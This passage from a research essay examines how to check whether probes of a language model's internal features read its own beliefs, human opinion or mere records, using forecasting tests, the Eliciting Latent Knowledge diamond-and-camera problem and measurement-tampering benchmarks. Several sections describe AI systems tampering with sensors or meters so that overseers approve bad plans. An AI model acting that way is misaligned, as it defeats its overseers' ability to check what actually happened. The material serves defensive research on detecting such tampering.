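Practical decisions also tend to raise conditional questions, such as whether crime will fall if a city cuts its police budget. If the city doesn't cut the budget, the question is never resolved. Astral Codex Ten describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to the same essay, leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. If the model's own belief and human belief share that error, outcomes about AI progress will do little to distinguish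 them.

### How well models predict experiments

Some older studies suggested that language models could predict experimental results better than experts. For BrainBench, published in 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues altered the results in abstracts of recent neuroscience papers. Models picked the original over the altered version about 81% of the time, and neuroscientists did so about 63% of the time. But the models only had to recognize the more plausible of two texts, and the experiments were already public.

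Luke Hewitt and colleagues avoided the second problem for some of their experiments. In 2024 they had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 survey experiments on Americans and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research* (2025) reports that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects, in many cases more reliably than human experts.

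Predicted effects can be the wrong size even when the correlation is high or the simulated answers resemble real people's. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that errors in the estimated effects varied widely with the intervention, the outcome and the way researchers prompted the model.

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on earlier results and gave it a tool for finding papers. On ideas about language processing, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance on the full set of questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extended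 this kind of test to 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Fine-tuning again improved accuracy, and models with only 8 billion parameters could then beat much larger frontier models.

A team with an ordinary model can't count on the advantage these fine-tuned models had. The team could fine-tune its model on past outcomes, but that would change the weights, so it would have to search for the candidate features again.

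In the natural sciences, recent models did little or no better than experts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores are lower than they would be on yes-or-no questions because many of the questions require a number or a free-form answer.

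The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence. If the own-belief candidate is equally poor at separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones, a human-belief candidate that reflects the experts' judgment could get a better Brier score even with the same number of right answers. However, Sehwag and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stronger ones have since appeared.

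Current models predict the results of small machine-learning experiments fairly well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. The models then made the changes and trained the resulting programs. Five models predicted each new score from the old program, its score and the proposed change.

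Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, meaning the real changes explained about half of the variation in its predictions. All five models underestimated the size of large changes. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of social-science experiments in which models instead overestimated effects.

R² varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. An average over a field can hide tasks on which a model has almost no predictive ability. The study also compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

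In one of their checks, Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.35 with the least reasoning before its answer and 0.49 with the most. A probe that reads the activations immediately after the question doesn't benefit from that reasoning. The team could include the model's written reasoning in the prompt, but that text may push every candidate toward the same answer.

Machine-learning experiments need only computing time. Experiments in other fields cost far more, and even writing questions about finished ones is expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time turning finished experiments into good questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. A team that also has to pay for the experiments can afford only a few, and should choose those that give the most information for the money.

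### Withheld and unpublished data

Since 1994, protein scientists have had an organized way to use results that exist but are not yet public. Every two years, contestants in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) try to use the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain to predict the shape it folds into.

The organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just determined or will determine soon. The laboratories hold back the shapes, and the organizers release only the sequences. Contestants submit their predictions by a deadline, usually within days for automated systems and weeks for groups that use human judgment. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratories' results without knowing who made each prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, and the result was hard to dispute because nobody could have fitted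 the system to unreleased shapes.

A team with candidate probes could use the same arrangement. An outside laboratory would withhold its measurements, a third party would write yes-or-no questions about them, and the team would submit each probe's answers before the laboratory released the measurements. If the measurements are already complete, the wait could be a few days. But the laboratory has to postpone publication, and the questions must cover things the model plausibly knows more about than specialists do. AlphaFold 2's success doesn't show whether a language model has such knowledge of proteins.

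Sealed tests are often small. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reports on a First Proof set of ten previously unseen mathematics problems, on which the best AI model scored 6. With so few problems, two candidate features might differ on only one or two.

Registered trials offer more outcomes. Economists often publish a trial's design before collecting data, and the results may follow years later. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used such registrations to write questions about trials whose results first became public in 2026. Two models drafted and reviewed the questions without seeing the papers. This produced 14,103 questions about trials that led to 39 papers, but most had no unique numerical answer in the papers. After matching, conversion to a common scale and quality checks,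 1,459 questions (about one in ten) from 36 papers remained.

Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare effects on, for example, income and school attendance. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for a forecast of no effect. The model did well against these simple forecasts, but the precondition concerns informed people, and economists who know the setting might also beat the simple forecasts.

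The supply of this material also shrinks with each new model. Papers from January 2026 onward were usable for GPT-5.5, but Astra's later training cutoff left only papers from May onward, a total of 21 papers and 862 questions. A team can save data that stay sealed for a future model, but not published results, which may end up in its training text.

### What a long wait costs

A probe works only with the model weights a team found it for. Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that the median model to lead its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. If every lead lasted that long, the model's seventh successor would be in the lead by the time a one-year question resolved. Even a quick test can be too slow, since a system has to wait 50 days for a place on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, about as long as the median lead.

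The team can keep the old weights and continue to use the winning probe, but the probe will then read the beliefs of a model with less knowledge than the best one available. A year's wait may be acceptable for an organization that runs the same model for years, but it is too long for a developer that wants to check its newest model before release.

Short-horizon questions reduce the wait. ForecastBench gives a preliminary ranking after at least 225 database questions have resolved, typically about ten days after a system enters. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these early rankings robust. But Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 and only one still did in April, as more questions resolved.

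Even with a stable score, a candidate can do well on a ten-day test by predicting little change, because most things stay the same over ten days. Own belief and human belief will tend to agree on such questions, so the team needs many more of them to find enough disagreements. A lead at ten days may also not last at longer horizons. Yann Riviere of the AI forecasting company Mantic believes that human judgment is still better over periods of years, according to Hindustan Times, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. If he is right, own belief could score higher than human belief at ten days and lower at one year, with neither probe changed.

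Early proxies are another way to save time. Instead of waiting 1,000 hours to see whether an alloy fails, a laboratory could measure how far it has stretched after 100 hours and predict failure from that. This works if the link between early stretching and later failure is well established. But engineers chose that link because they believe in it. If the model's prediction differs from theirs because the new alloy behaves differently, the proxy will favor the human-belief candidate when the full test would have favored the own-belief candidate.

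Market prices have the same weakness. A team could check whether the price moved toward one candidate's probability within a month and get a result long before the event. A later price contains news that people didn't have at labeling time, so it is some evidence. But it is still a human opinion, so using it to judge the human-belief candidate brings back the problem that outcomes were supposed to solve.

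Backtests need no wait at all, but they create other problems, above all that the model may already have read the answer.

Repeating the test for each new model is probably the best general solution, and it is less burdensome than it sounds if the team maintains a pool of open questions. Suppose the team adds 100 one-year questions every month. After a year, about 1,200 are open at any time. When a new model appears, the team finds the model's candidate features and records their answers to all 1,200. About 160 of the questions resolve in the next seven weeks, and more resolve every month after that.

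The early results from this pool have their own bias. A question that resolves within seven weeks has already been open for more than ten months, so the news may have made its answer fairly clear. Questions with most of their year left are more likely to produce disagreements, but they take the longest to resolve. The team can report a provisional winner from the early questions and check it against the later ones.

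Results for an old model may help with testing the next one. Human-belief candidates in both models track what the same people believe, so their outputs on the same questions should be similar. Own-belief candidates should differ more, since the newer model has learned more. If a candidate in the new model closely matches the old model's human-belief candidate, we can suspect that it also tracks human beliefs. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the new model might represent informed opinion better than the old one did, so a match should only be a starting guess.

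### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event, which may be false for a widely used model. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting probably already has a small effect on markets, because some of Mantic's customers use it when they trade. Suppose many investors read a model's forecast that a company will probably run out of money. If they stop lending to the company, it may fail because of the forecast.

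Suppose a group of events happens 50% of the time when left alone. Human belief gives 0.5, which is exactly right, and own belief gives 0.8, so own belief's average squared error is higher by 0.09. If people act on the model's forecast and raise the frequency to 56%, the gap falls to 0.054. At 65% the two candidates tie, and above that own belief has the lower error, even though its forecast was less accurate than people's before anyone acted on it.

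A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. A correct flood warning may lead a town to raise its barriers, so that the flood never comes. The outcome then counts against the candidate that predicted the flood.

Keeping the probes' answers secret removes only part of the model's influence on the outcomes. The public may be using the same model, and if its ordinary answers resemble its own belief, people are exposed to that belief anyway. The risk is greatest for prices, investment, elections and research funding, where many people may consult the same model before they act. Next month's rainfall is a safer subject, as are measurements already made and sealed.

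Whoever runs an experiment can also bias its result. In machine learning, a single model may propose a change, predict its effect and write the code. To check for this bias, Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The other results mostly differed because the idea left important choices to the model writing the code, or because one version failed, for example when the model set its own time limit and stopped the training early. A team can prevent differences in those choices by fixing every setting in advance, and it can give the work to a different model or to engineers who haven't seen the predictions.

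## Whether outcomes can tell truth from predicted observations

A team can score a candidate only against records of an event, such as a gauge reading or news report of a flood, or a laboratory's note that an alloy failed. The record candidate tracks these records. If a record is wrong in a way the model can predict, the record candidate will match it and a candidate that tracks the event itself will not.

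Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described a version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

### The diamond and the camera

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the machinery carries out those actions. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A sequence that stops a thief could produce the same footage as one that lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

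The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly in the second case. The developers therefore want to add a reporter, a second output of the same model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the building. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the thief has taken the diamond and the footage still shows it, the translator answers "no" and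 the simulator answers "yes". Mistaken labels favor the simulator, just as they favor the human-belief candidate.

The human-belief candidate tracks what informed people think at labeling time, so later events can expose its errors. The human simulator instead gives what an imaginary viewer would conclude after watching tomorrow's footage, as far as the model can predict that footage. This makes it a kind of record candidate on questions about the future. Waiting for the outcome doesn't expose it, because it already gives what people will conclude after they see the evidence.

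### A simulated person who reasons better

The imaginary viewer may also reason much better than any real one. Christiano and colleagues arrived at this possibility by considering a remedy in which a trusted person operates the building and tries to fool a colleague who watches the footage. The operator, who knows what happened, supplies the labels.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The colleague checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the colleague's reasoning gets this case wrong, so training would penalize it.

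But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for all 100 flaws. Perfect reasoning from everything people understand would take too much computation, so the report describes a reporter that reasons as well as its computation allows. This reporter is wrong about the operator's tricks only when the predictor has missed them too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the translator no longer fits the labels better.

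The two reporters still give different answers about tampering that nobody could understand. For example, a plan might exploit an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to every engineer. If the predictor had learned about the effect from data, the translator would report the tampering, but the simulator would not, however carefully its imaginary viewer reasoned.

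### How the wrong candidate wins

Suppose a team scores its candidates on 100 yes-or-no questions and the record is wrong on four of them. A candidate that is right about every event matches the record on 96 questions. A candidate that perfectly predicts the record matches it on all 100, so the team would choose the wrong one. If both candidates give only probabilities of 0 and 1, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0. Adding questions at the same error rate doesn't help, since on 1,000 questions the candidates would match the record on 960 and 1,000. Errors in the record have this effect whether they come from a faulty sensor or a mistaken ruling on how a question resolved.

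The evidence for the wrong candidate can look overwhelming. Suppose each candidate gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer it favors. On each of the four questions, the record candidate gave the recorded answer 0.95 and the other candidate gave it 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 19. Over four independent questions, the ratios multiply to 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1 in favor of the record candidate.

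However, to match the records perfectly, a candidate must predict which ones will be wrong. If the four errors are random slips, such as a clerk ticking the wrong box, it can do no better than give each true answer a probability of 0.96 instead of 1. Its expected Brier score is 0.0384, compared with 0.04 for the candidate that is certain and right about every event. A real test would hardly detect a difference of 0.0016.

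The team should therefore worry most about errors that the model can predict. A model may have learned in training that a government usually understates inflation, or that a type of gauge reads low in frost. The predictor in the diamond example can predict such errors even more easily, because its input includes the tampering plan.

An audit of the records can give some warning that a candidate predicts what was recorded rather than what happened. If the audit shows that each record has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, a candidate that is right about every event has only a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of matching all 100 records. A perfect score would then be a reason for suspicion. But real candidates also make mistakes about the events, so a score this clear is unlikely.

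### Checking a second channel

In April 2026, the betting platform Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. By the evening of April 15, the temperature there had peaked at 18.8 °C and begun to fall. The reading then jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The humidity reading fell sharply at about the same time. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 °C.

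A similar jump on April 6 had also coincided with a winning bet worth $14,000, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. France's weather service filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. Nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports came out, although members of a weather forum suspected a battery-powered hairdryer.

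Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighboring station recorded such a jump. Those stations are a second channel, another route by which information about the event reaches the scorer. If two channels each give the wrong answer on 4% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.16% of questions. When the channels disagree, the team can investigate or drop the question.

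The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. A thief who can hack one camera can often hack the one beside it, and ten news reports may all repeat the same press release. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, on April 19, but critics objected that the bets still depended on a single data provider. Polymarket didn't reverse the payouts, so a team that copied outcomes from the platform would still have the suspect answers.

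A language model would probably not have foreseen the jump in Paris, so the own-belief and record candidates would both have missed it. Christiano and colleagues thought that many independent sensors would be worthwhile but insufficient against a system that plans the tampering itself, because a capable enough system might find a way around all of them. They also thought it dangerous to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

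A record candidate can also adapt to a second channel if the question names it. The team should ask about the air temperature without naming an instrument, and can then choose the scoring instrument at random after the candidates have answered. A candidate that tracks one thermometer will be wrong whenever the team picks another thermometer with a different reading.

### Inspecting the thing itself

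Sometimes the team can check a fact directly instead of relying on the instruments that measure it. Someone can open the vault and test the stone. If a sensor indicates that an alloy specimen survived 1,000 hours in a furnace, a technician can examine the specimen for cracks under a microscope.

The team may not need many inspections. In the example with 100 questions, the two candidates disagree on only four, so the team only needs to inspect those. If the inspections are accurate, the candidate that is right about the events will match the results on all four.

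However, many facts don't last long enough to inspect. Technicians could examine the weather station at Charles de Gaulle afterward, but they couldn't go back and measure the air on the evening of April 15. An inspection may also come too late, for instance if the team wanted to know whether a plan was safe before carrying it out. An inspector can also be fooled. A good enough fake diamond will pass a visual check, and the inspection then produces another wrong record.

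### Staging the tampering

If the team arranges the tampering, it knows what happened without relying on the sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two cases with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, whereas the direct translator gives different answers.

A team could build such pairs in software, or in a real room with its own staff playing the thieves. It should then check whether each candidate's answers are correct, because a difference between the answers to the two cases proves little. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the footage. Such a reporter would give the two cases different answers about as often as an honest one, but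 it would often give each case the answer that belongs to the other.

Another proposal is to stage a series of thefts. The thief hides the pedestal from the camera behind a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and the time halves with each later attempt. By the tenth, say, the screen goes up between two frames and the footage contains no trace of it. The direct translator answers "stolen" every time, while the human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then switches to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed.

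The proposal was to train reporters not to change their answers abruptly when the predictor's activations change only slightly. The Center objected that a tiny change in activations may represent a large change in the world, just as adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A team that stages the thefts can avoid this objection because it can directly measure how much the thefts differ.

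Staged tests can cover only tricks that the staff can think of. The simulator that reasons as well as its computation allows would detect most of those tricks, so it could pass every staged test and still fail on the transistor effect that nobody understands.

### Benchmarks with planted tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets with planted tampering. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detection methods aren't given. In a trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, some examples have all positive measurements even though the true answer is no. Roger and colleagues call these examples fake positives. In a real positive, all the measurements are positive and the true answer is yes.

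The first collection consists of short Python programs, each of which starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault. A protector and a robber then take turns running a few commands. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that return the shine and the description, and then the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains.

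| Collection | Question | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness, description | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 10% of the untrusted set |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | 3,825 | 13% of all examples |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in an edited version | 5,313 | 2% of all examples |
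| Programs | Is the program correct? | Whether it passes each test case | 113,560 | 5% of the untrusted set |

Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements and then tried to turn them into detectors of the truth. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score works well for choosing between candidate features because every measurement is positive in both kinds of case, so a perfect record candidate rates them equally and scores 0.5. An imperfect one could score somewhat higher if it gave lower probabilities to positive measurements in cases with tampering, so the study included an ordinary predictor of the measurements as a baseline.

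One of their methods uses failed tampering, such as when a thief hacks only one of two cameras and leaves conflicting videos. It trains a probe to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, then applies the probe to examples in which every measurement is positive. The method works if the model represents successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering.

This probe did best on the stories but was far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on text properties. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines, but the paper describes the gap between them and a probe trained on the true answers as large in its results section and small in its summary. On the last collection, in which a faulty program can pass all its tests, no method clearly improved on the simplest baselines. The models' predictions of the measurements were also the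 least accurate there.

On the stories, baseline probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. Labels from easy cases can therefore lead a team to choose a candidate that does worse than guessing when the record is wrong.

These results are from 2023, and the models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves and did not train any AI to evade their detectors, so the methods may do worse against a system that hides what it is doing. In the stories, the "true" answer was GPT-4's opinion about whether a fictional plan would succeed, so there too the benchmark used a record in place of the truth.

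Later work has concentrated on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model's internal processing differs from its processing on trusted examples. A real diamond and a hacked camera can produce the same footage, but a model that predicts the footage may represent the two causes differently. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models that behave abnormally in certain contexts. Some did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They concluded that the approach may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

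A trusted set may contain tampering that nobody noticed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detection got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger for abnormal behavior that the detector was supposed to find. But a planted trigger is simpler than a falsified measurement, so the result may not carry over to sensors.

### A candidate that predicts every channel

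Suppose the team uses all these remedies and one candidate matches every result. That candidate may track the truth, or it may track what every channel anyone ever uses will show, including the inspections and the staff's reports of what they staged. Both possibilities imply the same results, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 no matter how many results arrive. Adding another channel doesn't help, because the second possibility already covers it. The two may differ on a question with no outcome, but then no result can count against either.

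The philosopher Bas van Fraassen drew a related distinction in *The Scientific Image* (1980) between true and empirically adequate scientific theories. A theory is true if everything it claims is so. It is empirically adequate if everything it claims about observable things and events, past, present and future, is so. A theory that uses electrons to explain the tracks in a cloud chamber could be empirically adequate even if there were no electrons. Van Fraassen held that science aims only for empirical adequacy, and that people can accept a theory while believing only that it is empirically adequate.

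But "observable" includes things that nobody has observed. The diamond is observable because a person standing in the vault would see it, even if nobody ever goes in. A theory that is right about the footage and wrong about the diamond is therefore not empirically adequate. The all-channel candidate can also fail this standard, since it may be wrong about a diamond that disappears without anyone ever checking. A candidate that met the standard would be right about diamonds, floods and cracked alloys, and could be wrong only about things that nobody could see, such as electrons. That would be enough for most practical purposes. The team's problem is that many observable facts are never observed, which is a more ordinary problem than the one that concerned van Fraassen.

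Scientific realists, who believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, argue that truth is the best explanation of success. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues similarly that the predictor could not have predicted the footage from a hacked camera without some information about the hacking.

A realist can extend this argument to the all-channel candidate. A camera, a set of scales and a jeweler usually agree about a diamond because the diamond is there. The easiest way to predict all three is probably to work out where the diamond is and then what each will indicate. The all-channel candidate depends on where the diamond is, which checks people will make and how each check could go wrong. The candidate that tracks the truth depends only on where the diamond is, so it is the simpler explanation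 of the same results.

This is a good reason to think the model represents the truth somewhere, but a weaker reason to think the winning probe reads that representation. Van Fraassen answered the miracle argument by comparing successful theories to surviving species, because scientists drop the theories that fail. Training similarly keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not it is true.

A feature that takes more computation may also be easier for a probe to find. Roger and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict whether all the measurements are positive is certain to have a direction in its activations for that prediction, but might not have one for the truth. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection to proposals that favor reporters using few of the predictor's activations, because working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than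 working out what is true.

### When the difference matters

Some people need to know the recorded temperature rather than the true one. The Paris airport has clients with parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement meets a set condition and requires no proof of loss. An insurer that sells such a policy needs to predict the thermometer reading, even if someone may be heating the thermometer with a hairdryer. Pilots at the same airport need to know the actual air temperature, because they use the temperature for takeoff and landing, as The Straits Times notes.

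Rare, random errors in the records do little harm to the comparison between own belief and human belief. Suppose own belief is right on 35 of the 50 questions where the two disagree. If 4% of the records are wrong, its expected score is 35 × 0.96 + 15 × 0.04 = 34.2, which is still much higher than human belief's. Errors that favor the common view are more serious. They can arise, for example, if a laboratory repeats a measurement only when the result surprises its engineers.

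On subjects with good records that no one has reason to falsify, the own-belief and record candidates will also give nearly the same answers. Choosing the record candidate by mistake then has little effect, as long as the team uses it only on those subjects.

The mistake becomes dangerous if the team uses the winning feature to approve the plans of an AI system that can alter the records. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant and could hack the electricity meters instead of generating power. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, four of which involve hacking the meters. The honest plans would produce readings of 80 to 100 megawatts, and the hacking plans would produce readings of 120. A test on randomly chosen plans would probably include few hacking plans or none, so the record candidate would look almost perfect. But if the system picks the plan with the highest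 predicted reading, it will always pick a hacking plan, and the record candidate will wrongly classify the claim that the plant is generating 120 megawatts as true.

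## Recording each candidate's prediction before the outcome is known

An outcome, such as a flood or the result of a furnace test, can count for or against a candidate only if the team can show what probability the candidate gave it beforehand. The team therefore writes each question as a pair of opposite statements and measures every candidate's score for both. It decides which end of each candidate's scale means "true" and converts the scores to probabilities. Then it stores the model, the probes and the probabilities with a date that outsiders can check, and changes nothing until the outcomes are known.

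### Writing the statements and reading the scores

A question needs a fixed period and a yes-or-no answer that someone can verify. In its instructions for writing questions, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguishes "by May 2027", which means any time from now until then, from "in May 2027", which means during that month.

The two statements must also cover every possibility. "The river will rise above 6 meters by May 31" and "The river will stay below 5 meters until May 31" are both false if the river peaks at 5.5 meters. The plain negation of the first statement, "The river will not rise above 6 meters by May 31", covers every other outcome.

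The negation should go in the statement, and the instruction around it should stay the same. When Jang and colleagues reversed the instruction to ask whether a conclusion did not follow or a response was unsafe, the scores of their ordinary readouts fell to 0.504 and 0.480, where 0.5 is chance. Scores also depend on where the probe reads the activations. Their readout for correct answers scored 0.741 right after the proposed answer and 0.812 after the model had also processed the question of whether that answer was correct.

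Including or omitting the final period can change a probe's score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and read the activations at the period. Without the period, the statement ends with the word that makes it true or false, and a probe can partly sort the statements by that word. In six models, such probes scored 0.534 on average before the first layer's computation.

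Suppose a candidate gives p⁺ = 0.80 to the statement that the river will rise and p⁻ = 0.30 to its negation. These don't add up to 1, so Burns and colleagues average the two resulting estimates:

q = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½ (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75

The team should keep p⁺ and p⁻ as well, because the average can hide an inconsistency between them. It should also keep the average activations that contrast-consistent search subtracts from the two versions. If the team recalculates them for each batch, the probability of a flood will depend on the other questions in the batch.

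### Fixing which end means "true"

With Vicidomini's method, as with contrast-consistent search, someone has to specify which end of the scale means "true". The method subtracts the activations for one statement in each pair from those for the other and finds the line along which these differences are largest. Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair reverses the sign of its difference, but the line stays the same.

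Published methods often use the scoring labels to choose which of a probe's two directions means "true", as Burns and colleagues did. On 50 questions, a probe that guesses at random gets 25 right on average, but about 28 if the team may pick the better direction afterward.

The damage is much greater on disagreement questions. If the own-belief candidate is right on 35 of 50, the human-belief candidate is right on the other 15, because it gives the opposite answer each time. But if the team reverses the human-belief candidate's direction, it is also right on 35. The two candidates will therefore always tie if the team uses those outcomes to set each one's direction.

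The team can instead use trivial known facts to decide which end of each candidate's scale means "true". Serious candidates don't differ on facts such as Paris being in France or 7 being less than 9, so using these facts can't favor one candidate over another. The team scores each candidate on a few dozen of them and picks the orientation that gets most of them right. Even a candidate that is right on only 70% of such facts would end up reversed about 3% of the time with 21 facts, and almost never with 101.

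The facts should be worded like the questions. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Such a candidate would point the right way for "The river will rise" and the wrong way for "The river will not rise". A direction based on both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

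Reversing such a candidate only for negated statements would be a poor repair. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that reversing a probe changes a score of *a* to 1 − *a* but doesn't reveal which feature the probe reads. The team should search again using both negated and non-negated statements.

Some methods find which end of a candidate means "true" without using labels. Burns and colleagues suggested using two statements that the candidate puts at opposite ends. Exactly one must be true, so "both are true" should land at the false end and "at least one is true" at the true end. This works only if the model represents such combinations. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) briefly trains the probe on the model's activations for the answer words, which occasionally picks the wrong end.

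A candidate whose direction is known can also be used to orient another. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which concerns combining several unreliable labelers, shows that knowing one labeler's direction can be enough to work out the rest from how often the labelers agree. The simplest version of the method assumes that the labelers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for probes that read the same model. Trivial facts are easy to collect, so the team may as well use them to check each candidate separately.

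### Turning scores into probabilities

Many probes measure how far a statement lies from a boundary between true and false, then squeeze that distance into the range from 0 to 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this rescaling doesn't make the result calibrated, so the number isn't necessarily a probability.

Poor calibration can cancel a large lead in accuracy. Suppose the own-belief candidate is right on 35 of 50 disagreement questions and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, while a human-belief candidate is right on only 15 but always gives its answer a probability of 0.55. Both get a Brier score of 0.2725.

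Platt scaling is a common remedy, which *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies to truth probes that don't produce probabilities themselves. It converts a score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

a and b are chosen to fit examples with known answers. For a pair of statements, s can be the logarithm of the odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). Setting b to zero then keeps the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1. With a = 0.5, the earlier probability of 0.75 for the river becomes 0.63.

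Resolved forecasting questions are better for choosing a than trivial factual statements, as long as the model hasn't read the answers. Trivial statements are unsuitable because a good candidate separates the true ones from the false ones perfectly. The fit then keeps improving as a grows, which pushes every forecast toward 0 or 1. The team should use the same questions for every candidate and leave them out of the final comparison. It should also require a to be positive, so that the scaling can't reverse a candidate's direction.

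This treatment also corrects for overconfidence in people's opinions, which makes the human-belief candidate somewhat harder to outperform. With b at zero, scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so the team can report the number of correct predictions beside the Brier score as a check that doesn't depend on the value of a.

### Storing the record

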